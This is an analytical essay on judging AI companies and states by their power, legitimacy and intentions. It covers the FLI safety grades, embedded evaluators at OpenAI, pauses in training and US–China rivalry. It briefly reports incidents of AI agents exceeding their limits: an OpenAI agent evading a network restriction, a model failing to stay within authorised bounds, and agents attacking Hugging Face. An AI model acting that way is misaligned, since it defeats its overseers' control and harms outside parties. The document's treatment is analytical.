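- The test of process separates methods that people widely accept as fair, such as building better products or winning elections, from fraud, coercion and evasion of the law.
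- Accountability depends on whether courts, elections, a free press or other institutions can check the power.
- Transparency depends on whether the actor works openly or relies on concealment.

AI companies gain power through a fair process when they win customers with a better model. They do less well on accountability, as the Future of Life Institute found that almost none gets a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement, which restrains a person from criticising the company, and this counts against it on transparency.

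Anthropic instructs Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, including Anthropic itself. If the training works, a faction inside the company would find it harder to use Claude for a coup. But Anthropic both wrote the standard and trains the model, so outsiders still have to trust the company not to train Claude to stop refusing.

### What the AI Safety Index measures

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, regularly grades AI companies on their safety practices. For its fourth edition, in summer 2026, it gathered evidence on nine companies from company documents, benchmark results, news reports and a 35-question survey. It gathered evidence until 3 June and sorted it into 37 indicators in six domains.

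Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew about. They graded against absolute standards rather than ranking the companies, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the domain grades.

| Company | Overall grade and score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance and accountability | Answered the survey |
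|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | C- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | D- | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | No |

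The scores run from 0 to 4.3, and OpenAI's 2.28 appears as a C+ elsewhere in the same publication. A gap as small as the one between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is not meaningful. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether the experts agreed about a company or had opposite views that averaged out.

Anthropic's lead comes mainly from governance, safety frameworks and openness. But Anthropic and OpenAI both get a D+ in existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling AI at least as capable as people. These grades therefore give anyone worried mainly about loss of control little reason to prefer one company to the other. The reviewers found that even the three leading companies had no explicit safety strategy, and that their better marks came from research and support for outside researchers.

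The overall grade does not measure benevolence either. A selfish company with thorough testing and good paperwork could outscore a well-meaning one that published nothing. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice, that it must assume official reports are true, and that safety culture is hard to observe.

These limits matter particularly for Chinese companies. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published safety frameworks, and the institute says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own choices. The institute explained Chinese law to reviewers to make the comparison fairer, but an observer still learns little about how these companies would act without legal requirements.

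Some indicators measure cooperation with the institute itself. Companies gain credit for answering its survey and for endorsing the October 2025 statement it organised, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. A developer could lose marks for rejecting that policy even if its reasons were honest.

The reviewers' evidence also ended about a month before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had just ranked first in risk assessment, partly because of its outside testing, but the reviewers noted that this testing finished only after a period of broad use inside OpenAI, which left the risks during that period largely unexamined. The attack happened during internal testing, so the reviewers' written comments were more useful than the grade for anticipating it.

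### Which evidence is hardest to fake

The Future of Life Institute concluded that reassuring talk from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverges from how their companies act commercially and on legislation. This makes stated commitments a poor guide to conduct. The economist Michael Spence described when an action is a better guide in his 1973 article *Job Market Signaling*. Applied to AI, his reasoning is that an action separates careful developers from careless ones when

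*C*(careful) < *B* < *C*(careless),

where *B* is what a developer gains from seeming careful and each *C* is what the action costs that kind of developer. The careful developer then finds the action worthwhile, and the careless one does not. An action that costs both the same reveals nothing, however expensive it is.

| Evidence, from easiest to hardest to fake | What it costs a careless developer | How it can still mislead |
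|---|---|---|
| Mission statement | Almost nothing | Leaders can reinterpret or abandon it |
| Voluntary accord | Some embarrassment if it breaks its word | Signatories interpret vague terms for themselves |
| Outside evaluators | Exposure of faults in whatever they can inspect | The company decides what they can inspect |
| Paused training or a cancelled release | Time, revenue and perhaps its lead | The company might have done the same for selfish reasons |
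| Records outside the company's control | Usually impossible to fake | Critics and rivals have motives too |

A developer can publish a mission statement regardless of its intentions. OpenAI sacrificed nothing by promising to assist a safety-conscious rival, although keeping that promise would require a large sacrifice. The index also records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous.

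The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is somewhat stronger, because its signatories made public commitments to a government. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The signatories include the highest-graded company in the index and one with a failing grade, so a signature does very little to distinguish careful developers from careless ones. How they later act under the accord could reveal more.

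### Letting evaluators inside

Amodei pledged in September 2026 that Anthropic would embed independent evaluators in the company with access like that of employees. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four research organisations as the company's assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented the programme as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord.

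In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. He thought it plausible that the terms satisfy the accord, and noticed that OpenAI cited the accord but left out Altman's stronger promise.

The access varies a good deal. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them and whether anyone would detect it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour,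 and will set its own priorities within an agreed scope. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve the members of the assessment teams and choose which employees they talk to. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the objection rests largely on terms that OpenAI and the assessors published. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, adds that only two of the four teams seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded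 evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other staff.

These restrictions matter because a company can be truthful about everything it shows and still steer evaluators away from what would embarrass it. Informal conversations are one of the few ways for evaluators to learn what to look for. METR proposed in October that evaluators should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged that its first assessment would be narrower than METR proposed.

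Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI has a useful safeguard against selective access. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Many refusals would therefore count against OpenAI even if the report contained no damaging finding.

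The pilot also gives evaluators much more time than they had after the Hugging Face attack. According to Mother Jones, the three outside researchers who investigated it had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work often contained errors or missed important details.

### Restraint that costs something

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in the summer of 2026. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI described a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

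The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got around a network restriction and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other training, testing and operation of its most capable models wherever they used tools. A few days later Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

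These decisions cause delays that competitors could exploit, so they are better evidence than any promise. But they are evidence of caution rather than benevolence. A selfish company would also want its model to stay within its authorised limits, because attacks on outsiders would lose it customers and attract lawsuits.

The commercial explanation also has more specific support. All of OpenAI's pauses followed incidents, when regulators and the public were paying close attention and continuing as normal would have looked reckless. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that Anthropic was a few months from selling shares to the public. Investors may pay more for a company that seems to be in control of its models. The two companies also slowed down at about the same time, so each risked losing less ground to the other.

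The pauses are still some evidence of OpenAI's character, even if it had commercial motives for them. A careful developer has more reason to pause than a careless one, because it values the time to find out what went wrong. It would also be odd to expect a sincere company to show its sincerity only by acting against its interests. But since pausing was both prudent and in OpenAI's interest, an observer should raise their estimate of its caution somewhat and leave their estimate of its benevolence about the same.

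California sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, and that OpenAI's culture puts growth and speed ahead of safety. These are an opponent's allegations, but the case may force OpenAI to produce internal records that it did not choose to publish.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, less than two months after shelving GPT-6.1. It had said it would resume training only when confident of additional safeguards, so it may have fixed the problem or lost patience. Independent tests of whether the new model stays within its authorised limits would help show which, especially if the testers could see the results that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1.

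## Judging the intentions and legitimacy of states

A government can take over a company on its territory, so a good opinion of the company is worth little if the government would misuse what it took. Nobody grades governments on how they would handle AGI in the way the Future of Life Institute grades companies on safety. People who compare them generally rely on one of two criteria:

- The regime criterion looks at how a state governs at home: whether voters can remove its rulers, whether courts and legislatures limit them, and whether it respects people's rights.
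- The conduct criterion looks at how a state behaves abroad: whether it attacks other countries, respects their sovereignty and keeps its agreements.

Both criteria seem sensible, but they lead to different judgments of the United States and China. People who disagree about which country should lead in AI may agree on most of the facts but use different criteria.

### The case for judging by regime

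The regime criterion covers restraints inside a state, such as a court that blocks an order or an election that the rulers lose. These matter because little outside the state could restrain it once it had a decisive strategic advantage.

How a government treats its own people is also the closest available evidence of how it would treat everyone else after winning. Foreigners can usually resist a state or bargain with it, but after a decisive victory they would be in roughly the same position as its citizens, who mostly have to live with what it decides. A government that already jails its critics at home could then jail many more in other countries.

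Critics reply that authoritarian rule describes how a country is governed internally, and that foreigners should judge a country by whether it is aggressive toward others. Many autocracies leave their neighbours alone. Amodei, who has warned about China's surveillance state, concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression there.

AI could extend repression beyond a country's borders. Controlling a foreign population has required soldiers to occupy the territory, officials who speak the language, and informers. These people are expensive, and they sometimes refuse orders. An AI system that reads and translates everyone's messages could replace the informers, and autonomous weapons could replace many of the soldiers. A government that had built such a system to control its own citizens could use it on another country's citizens at little extra cost.

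The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks Beijing worries about AI helping to start a mass movement that could topple the Communist Party. That fear might give Beijing a motive to control exiles and foreign websites as well as its own citizens.

AGI would weaken democratic restraints. Elected leaders hesitate over wars partly because voters' relatives die in them, and soldiers can refuse an unlawful order. Both restraints would be weaker for a government with autonomous weapons. A country's present democracy score therefore reflects restraints that AGI might remove.

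The most widely used scores come from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg. Democracy Without Borders reports that V-Dem counts China among the world's autocracies. The United States scores much higher, but its score is falling fast. According to the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, V-Dem gave the country 0.57 out of 1 for 2025, its lowest score since 1965, and reclassified it from a liberal democracy to an electoral democracy. *US democracy score drops 24% in a single year* (2026) reports that the country's rank fell from 20th to 51st among 179 countries.

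The decline is worst in the restraints that matter most here, those that Congress and the courts place on the president. V-Dem's measures of these restraints fell to their lowest levels in more than a century. Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) likewise describes an expansion of executive power that has severely weakened checks and balances. V-Dem's scores rely on expert judgement, so other experts might put the fall at more or less than 24%. The direction still matters to anyone who favours the United States on the grounds that its president has to answer to other institutions.

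### The case for judging by conduct

Robert Wright argued the opposite in his newsletter Nonzero in February 2026. He grants for the sake of argument that China's political system makes a Chinese victory distinctively worrying, but asks why an American victory isn't worrying too, in a different way.

Wright's test is the United Nations Charter's ban on unprovoked attacks across borders. By his count China last attacked a sovereign country in 1979, when it invaded Vietnam and withdrew after a month. Since then, he lists the following American violations:

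- the invasions of Grenada (1983), Panama (1989) and Iraq (2003)
- the bombing of Serbia (1999)
- the air strike in Iraq that killed Iran's top military commander (2020)
- the air attack on Iran (June 2025)
- the invasion of Venezuela (January 2026)

He leaves out cases he considers arguable, such as Syria and Libya. When he wrote, American forces were gathering for another attack on Iran, and a war followed.

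Wright imagines an extraterrestrial who has watched the Earth for fifty years. A friend asks which country would do more damage with a technology that gave it control of the planet. Wright doubts that the answer would obviously be China.

The argument is strong because it concerns the people with the least protection. About 96% of humanity lives outside the United States and has no vote there. American elections and courts mainly protect people in America, and every attack on Wright's list happened while those institutions were working. Political scientists have found that democracies rarely fight one another, but this offers little comfort to non-democracies, which democracies have often fought.

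Conduct is also more difficult to fake than stated principles, because a government can write an admirable constitution and ignore it but can't credibly deny having invaded another country.

Wright's test is generous to China, however. In 1988 Chinese forces killed 64 Vietnamese at Johnson South Reef, in a part of the South China Sea that both countries claim. China's coastguard obstructs Philippine ships in the same sea. Beijing also reserves the right to take Taiwan by force. Wright's test counts only attacks on sovereign states, and most governments do not recognise Taiwan as one, so the test might not count an invasion of Taiwan, even one that killed hundreds of thousands of people.

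China also had fewer opportunities. For most of the period since 1979 it could not have sent an army to another continent, so its record is weak evidence of what it would do with overwhelming power. America's record is stronger evidence, because the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons until 1949 and no equal for years after the Soviet Union collapsed. It did not use either advantage to conquer its main rivals, but it did attack several weaker countries.

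The United States and China both have poor records on international rulings and agreements. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The United States rejected the judgment, as China did in 2016 when a tribunal ruled against its claims in the South China Sea. The United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, and Britain accuses China of breaking the treaty on the handover of Hong Kong.

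| Test | United States | China | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on rulers | Electoral democracy, declining quickly | Autocracy | AGI could weaken the limits |
| Attacks on other countries since 1979 | Seven by February 2026, on Wright's count | One, on Wright's count | China had less ability to attack |
| International rulings | Rejected the 1986 judgment on Nicaragua | Rejected the 2016 ruling on the South China Sea | Courts hear only the cases that states bring |
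| Claims on territory | President Trump has demanded Greenland | Claims Taiwan and most of the South China Sea | A claim may never lead to force |

On this evidence, the United States has the better regime and China has the better record on open attacks. Which criterion matters more depends on the size of the winner's lead. If the winner gained a decisive strategic advantage, people everywhere would depend on its internal restraints, so its regime would matter more. If it gained only a modest lead, other countries would remain independent and would mainly need to know whether it would attack or coerce them, and its record abroad is a better guide to that than its regime.

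Neither the United States nor China would be a legitimate ruler of the world. A world government chosen only by American voters would answer to about 4% of the people it affected, and one chosen by the Chinese Communist Party would answer to even fewer. The regime criterion can show that one state would be a less bad ruler than the other, but not that either should rule.

### What people in other countries think

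Public opinion is similarly divided. Schulman, Silver and colleagues (2026) surveyed 42,151 people in 36 countries between February and May 2026 for the Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* A median of 39% said that the American government respects its people's freedoms, compared with 26% for China's government. But in the 17 middle-income countries where Pew asked about foreign policy, a median of 75% said that the United States interferes in other countries' affairs, compared with 45% for China.

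Pew has also asked people whom they trust to regulate AI effectively. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports results from 25 countries. *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports newer results from 12 others.

| | 2025 survey | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 25, mostly high-income | 12, mostly middle-income |
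| Adults | 28,333 outside the United States and 3,605 in it | 13,696 |
| Dates | 8 January to 26 April 2025 | 8 February to 13 May 2026 |
| Median who trust the EU | 53% | 34% |
| Median who trust the United States | 37% | 35% |
| Median who trust China | 27% | 43% |

No country was in both surveys, so the figures do not show that China overtook the EU in trust within a year, or that anyone changed their mind. The 2026 survey included Pakistan, Bangladesh and Malaysia, where people trust China most. The 2025 survey included nine EU members, which may have raised the EU's score. In those members a median of 54% trusted the EU, compared with 48% in the other countries.

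The headline of *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, is accurate for the newer survey. But someone who read only the headline would not know that China had come last a year earlier in a different set of countries.

Even within one survey, countries differ widely in ways the median doesn't show. In 2025, 79% of Nigerians trusted China to regulate AI, and the same share trusted the United States. In Japan, 7% trusted China and 41% trusted the United States. The median also counts each country equally, whatever its population.

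Whether people trust a country on AI depends heavily on whether they like that country in general. Among Turks, 57% of those with a favourable view of the United States trusted it on AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. Political leaning matters too. In Australia, 53% of people on the right trusted the United States on AI, compared with 15% of those on the left.

How much people like a country may even affect their views on matters of fact. Schulman and colleagues found that 35% of Mexicans think China's government respects its people's freedoms, while 20% think the American government does. No standard comparison of the two governments supports that ranking, which is easier to understand as anger at the American government.

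How much people like a country can also change faster than its political system. In 20 countries that Pew surveyed every year, the median share with a favourable view of the United States fell from 58% in 2023 to 36% in 2026. The median for China rose from 32% to 46%, although the Communist Party governed in much the same way throughout. Anyone who used these figures to measure benevolence would have ranked the United States above China in 2025 and below it in 2026.

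Whether people trust an actor to regulate AI is also a poor measure of whether they would trust it with AGI. Pew asked about regulating AI "effectively", which is mainly a question about ability. Someone might expect Beijing to control its AI companies very effectively and still dread Beijing controlling a superintelligence. Regulation also suggests product rules and enforcement within one country, whereas an AGI race could decide who has power over everyone.

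Many respondents had also thought little about the technology. In 2025 a median of 34% had heard or read a lot about AI, and 14% had heard nothing. They did not have to consider power either. The EU came first in 2025, although no European company is close to leading the race. People may trust the EU with AI partly because it seems unable to dominate them.

The public can misjudge power as well as intentions. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* reports that in June 2026, 36% of Americans thought China was ahead in developing AI and only 12% thought the United States was. 18% thought the two were about equal, and most of the rest were unsure. In fact, the United States leads in computing power and model capability, though not in deployment. Singer's formula for perceived threat implies that Americans who overestimate China's capability will feel more threatened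 even if they judge its intentions correctly.

### How each side misreads the other

Governments have better information than the public, but they make a characteristic error about each other. The political scientist John Herz named it the security dilemma in 1950. It develops in steps:

1. One state fears another and arms to protect itself. It knows its own motives, so it regards its arms as defensive.
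2. The other state can see the arms but not the motives. It prepares for the worst by arming too.
3. The state that armed first takes this as proof that its fear was justified, and it arms further.

Both states end up less safe, even if neither wanted to attack. Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), argued that the danger is greatest when attacking is easier than defending and when offensive weapons look the same as defensive ones. Advanced AI meets the second condition. A model that can find flaws in software can help repair or exploit them, and an observer who sees only a data centre cannot tell which its owner intends.

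In September 2026, Amodei called for developers to slow down for safety reasons, and said that this would require cooperation with China. He also wanted the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. The New Indian Express' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* reports that China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

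In Amodei's view, the restrictions make it safer for American companies to slow down, because China is less likely to overtake them. But to Beijing, a competitor is asking everyone to slow down while insisting that China stay behind. Someone who already distrusts the United States could reasonably find Amodei's proposal hostile.

Each side also suspects the other of exploiting safety concerns. According to The Week, Chinese leaders see talk of safety rules as an attempt to hold China back so that America can monopolise AI. Kat Cammack, a Republican member of Congress, thinks Beijing is exploiting Americans' fears and would be happy to see Washington slow itself down. Chinese experts in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* blame American anxiety for distorting policy (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*).

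Verification would help, but those who most need it may not believe it is possible. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quotes David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, as saying that with China "we don't have trust and we can't verify". If he is right that nobody could check whether China had slowed down, the US might keep racing even if China were keeping its word.

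Military AI could make states misread each other's intentions much faster. BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* describes a dialogue between experts from Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing. They warned that an automated defence system might respond to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for a deliberate attack and retaliate before officials knew what had happened. They recommended a hotline for AI incidents. Axios reported that Washington announced a channel for such incidents after Trump met President Xi Jinping later in September.

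The security dilemma explains how two states that mainly want security can come to fear each other. Chinese and American efforts to build better AI are therefore weak evidence of aggressive aims, because a frightened defensive state would make the same effort. But the dilemma does not show that either state is harmless. If one of them wants domination, arming against it is sensible and reassuring it could be a serious mistake.

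### Who gains from describing a race

Companies can make these fears worse, because a dangerous rival is a good argument for whatever they want from government. Transformer collected examples from the American technology industry:

| Year | Who | What they said about China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman | It had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions in government funding |
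| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg | Its companies would pull ahead if America restricted innovation | Lighter regulation |
| 2024 | A website funded by the investors Andreessen Horowitz | A Californian bill would let it take the lead | Defeat of a bill requiring safety tests |
| 2025 | OpenAI | America had to prevail over its autocratic AI | Faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules, among other things |

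Altman made his claim to American intelligence officials, one of whom later concluded that it was just a sales pitch. In its 2025 submission to the Trump administration, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal. Companies also draw opposite conclusions from the rivalry. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, wants tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

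These examples show that companies promoted the idea of a race and stood to benefit from it, but not that they invented it. China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030, and American defence circles took notice at once. Transformer accepts that some people who warn about China sincerely believe what they say.

A self-serving claim can also be true. What matters is how much more likely a speaker would be to make the claim if it were true than if it were false:

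*P*(statement | claim true) / *P*(statement | claim false).

If Altman would have told officials about a Chinese AGI project whether or not one existed, this ratio is about 1. His statement should then not change their estimate, and they would need other evidence.

The claim that China is racing towards AGI is much more doubtful than the claim that its government is repressive, which does not depend on AI companies. Transformer notes that China's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for the technology, does not mention AGI, and that the government has not pooled computing power into one national project. In its latest five-year plan, from March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" towards general AI.

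However, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and the Jamestown Foundation argues that the goal has quietly become central to Beijing's strategy. A government might also keep such a goal out of its public plans. The evidence is consistent with China wanting AGI but giving higher priority to using AI in its economy, though it does not rule out a more determined effort to build AGI.

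The most important claim, that China would use AGI to dominate other countries, has the least direct evidence. Some people infer it from China's regime and others reject it because of China's conduct, so they are again disagreeing about which of the two criteria to use.

Talk of a race can also help create one. The Trump administration opened its 2025 AI plan by declaring that the United States is racing for global dominance. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. A Chinese participant pointed out that this opening made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures. If they lose, China will become more like the rival that American companies described.

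Transformer has interests of its own, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic and has funded research organisations that influenced American policy on chips. The article discloses this and criticises the ideas those organisations promoted, so it is not obviously serving its funder. Chinese state media gain from the opposite story, in which American hostility is the main obstacle to cooperation. This self-interest is a reason to discount claims from *Global Times*, as it is for OpenAI's.

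### Checking a verdict on a state

Saying who is judging matters as much for states as for developers. The claim that the world trusts China more on AI was roughly true of the median in 12 countries in early 2026, but false of the median in 25 others the year before. Two security experts, such as a Philippine admiral and a Venezuelan official, could also disagree about which great power is the greater threat because different powers have threatened their countries.

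Judging states fairly also means applying one standard to all of them. One way to check is to swap the states' names. For example, an American who considers the invasion of Venezuela justified because its government was bad should ask whether China could use the same justification against a government it considers bad. Similarly, Wright counts American economic pressure on Iran and Cuba against the United States, so he should also count China's trade restrictions on Australia and Lithuania against China. The cases differ in severity, so they should get different weights, but neither should be left out.

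Observers should say in advance what would change their minds. Someone who prefers the United States because of its institutions should trust it less if a president ignored the Supreme Court or refused to leave office after losing an election, and more if Congress regained control over decisions to go to war. Someone who prefers China because it has started fewer wars should reconsider if it blockaded Taiwan or used its growing navy to seize disputed islands.

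If either government let foreign inspectors verify how it uses its largest data centres, that would be relevant evidence under both criteria, because the government would be accepting a limit on its power that other countries could check. The evidence would matter more if the government accepted inspection while it was ahead, when it had the most to lose.

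## Combining the two judgements into categories

An observer who has judged each actor's power and character can combine the two judgements by placing the actors in a grid of high and low scores, multiplying the scores, or sorting the actors into named types. These methods can rank the same actors differently. Game theorists also model how power and mistrust change what the actors do.

### Grids and products

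A grid divides each axis at a cut-off, which gives four cells:

| | Low benevolence | High benevolence |
|---|---|---|
| High power | Could do great harm and might choose to | Could do great harm but probably wouldn't choose to |
| Low power | Might choose to do harm but can do little | Means well but can do little |

Grids are easy to read, and they keep the two judgements separate, so a reader who disputes one can still use the other. An actor with enormous power stays in the top row however benevolent it seems, so a good rating on one judgement can't hide a bad rating on the other. Yudkowsky's checklist is stricter, because he wanted a project to be adequate on all six dimensions.

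Sorting actors into a grid loses detail, because two actors in the same cell look alike even if one is barely above the cut-off and the other is far above it. A two-by-two grid also allows only one judgement of character alongside power. Rating power, benevolence, caution and legitimacy separately as high or low would take 16 cells.

Multiplying the scores, as Singer did with capability and intent, means that halving an actor's power exactly offsets doubling its malevolence. Multiplication makes sense if the scores are probabilities, because the chance that an actor wins times the chance that it would misuse a victory is the chance that both happen.

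Multiplying power by malevolence makes much less sense when both are marks out of five. Suppose actor X scores 5 for power and 1 for malevolence, while actor Y scores 2 for both. The products are 5 and 4, so X looks more dangerous. On a scale from 0 to 4, the same judgements would give X scores of 4 and 0, and Y scores of 1 and 1. The products would then be 0 and 1, so Y would look more dangerous, although the observer's opinion of both actors has not changed.

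### An invented example

Multiplying the two judgements can mislead even when both are real probabilities. Suppose A and B are racing to build superintelligence, and an observer assigns them the invented numbers below. There is a 0.3 chance that neither wins.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Chance of misusing victory | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Product | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Chance that victory ends badly, including loss of control | 0.44 | 0.72 |
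| Product including loss of control | 0.22 | 0.144 |

On the simple product, B looks slightly worse. It is less likely to win, but much more likely to misuse a victory.

The observer then remembers that either winner might lose control of its AI, and puts that chance at 0.3. An actor can only misuse an AI that it still controls, so the chance that A's victory ends badly is

0.3 + (0.7 × 0.2) = 0.44.

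The same calculation for B gives 0.72. Multiplying each actor's figure by its chance of winning gives 0.22 for A and 0.144 for B, so A now looks worse. A's intentions haven't changed, but both actors are equally likely to lose control if they win, and A wins more often.

A small risk of losing control is enough to reverse the order. If this risk is *r*, the product is 0.10 + 0.40*r* for A and 0.12 + 0.08*r* for B. A therefore looks worse than B whenever *r* is above 6.25%.

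The products measure each actor's contribution to the total danger of 0.364, about 60% of which comes from the possibility that A wins. But to decide whose victory is preferable, the observer should compare 0.44 with 0.72, which favours A.

Someone who confused these questions might try to stop A because its product is larger. If B then gained all of A's chance of winning, the total danger would rise from 0.364 to 0.504. Hindering A reduces the total danger only if B gains less than about 61% of the chance of winning that A loses.

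### Schweller's animals

Named types describe how an actor is likely to behave, which a score alone can't do. In *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994), the political scientist Randall Schweller sorted states into four types named after animals. He thought theories of alliances, including Walt's, had neglected states that want more than they have.

Schweller compared *x*, how much a state will sacrifice to extend what it values, with *y*, how much it will sacrifice to defend what it already has. The state's interest is *x* − *y*. The state is satisfied with the existing order if the result is negative and wants to change it if the result is positive.

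| Type | Cost it will pay to defend | Cost it will pay to extend | Expected behaviour | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | High | Low | Resists aggressors, or leaves the job to others | The United States, if it mainly wants to keep its lead |
| Lamb | Low | Low | Appeases the strong, joins them or keeps its distance | A small country that rents all its AI from abroad |
| Jackal | High | Higher | Follows a likely winner for a share of the gains | A country that backs the leader in return for chips |
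| Wolf | Much lower than the cost it will pay to extend | Very high | Takes great risks to expand | A faction that would risk human extinction to rule the world |

The lion is the only real actor in the table, because calling a real state a jackal or wolf would require good evidence of its aims. Even the lion classification is debatable. Someone who sees the Trump administration's race for global dominance as protecting an existing position will call it a lion, while someone who sees it as expanding American control may call it something closer to a wolf.

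Schweller's most useful addition is the jackal, a dissatisfied state that joins a strong aggressor for profit. Walt expected states to ally against whoever threatened them most, but Schweller argued that dissatisfied states often side with the aggressor. For example, Bavaria, Baden and other middle-sized German states voluntarily joined Napoleon, who enlarged them at the expense of tiny ones. An actor with great power and bad intentions may therefore attract partners if it can offer them enough.

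However, Schweller's formula does not include power. He adds it in his descriptions, calling lions powers "of the first rank" and lambs weak. This leaves some actors without a type. A cautious great power with limited ambitions might have a jackal's score, but it has no stronger leader to follow. China could fit this description if it wants Taiwan and regional influence but not world domination.

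Subtracting also discards information. If the costs a state would bear to defend what it has and to extend it are each scored from 0 to 10, a lamb that scores 1 on both has an interest of 0. A state that scores 9 on both also has an interest of 0, although it would fight hard for both.

In *Revising order or challenging the balance of military power?*, Cooley, Nexon and Ward (2019) criticise schemes that place states on a single scale from satisfied to revolutionary. They distinguish wanting to change the rules of the international order from wanting to change who holds power. In AI, a company may want to overtake the leader while keeping the rules as they are, whereas the Future of Life Institute wants a ban on developing superintelligence and has no model of its own to promote.

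### Stakeholder classes

Another set of types comes from business research. Mitchell, Agle and Wood (1997), in *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience*, classify the people and groups with a claim on a company's attention by three attributes:

- Power is the ability to make the company do what they want.
- Legitimacy means that others accept their claim as proper.
- Urgency means that the claim matters greatly to them and cannot wait.

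The combinations give seven classes. The examples below are illustrations from the point of view of OpenAI's managers.

| Class | Attributes | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Dormant | Power | A foreign spy agency that could steal OpenAI's models but isn't trying to |
| Discretionary | Legitimacy | University researchers who would like more access |
| Demanding | Urgency | A stranger who insists that ChatGPT is conscious and must go free today |
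| Dominant | Power, legitimacy | A large investor with no immediate complaint |
| Dangerous | Power, urgency | Criminals who steal a model and demand a ransom |
| Dependent | Legitimacy, urgency | Hugging Face while OpenAI's agents were attacking it |
| Definitive | All three | California's attorney general after suing OpenAI |

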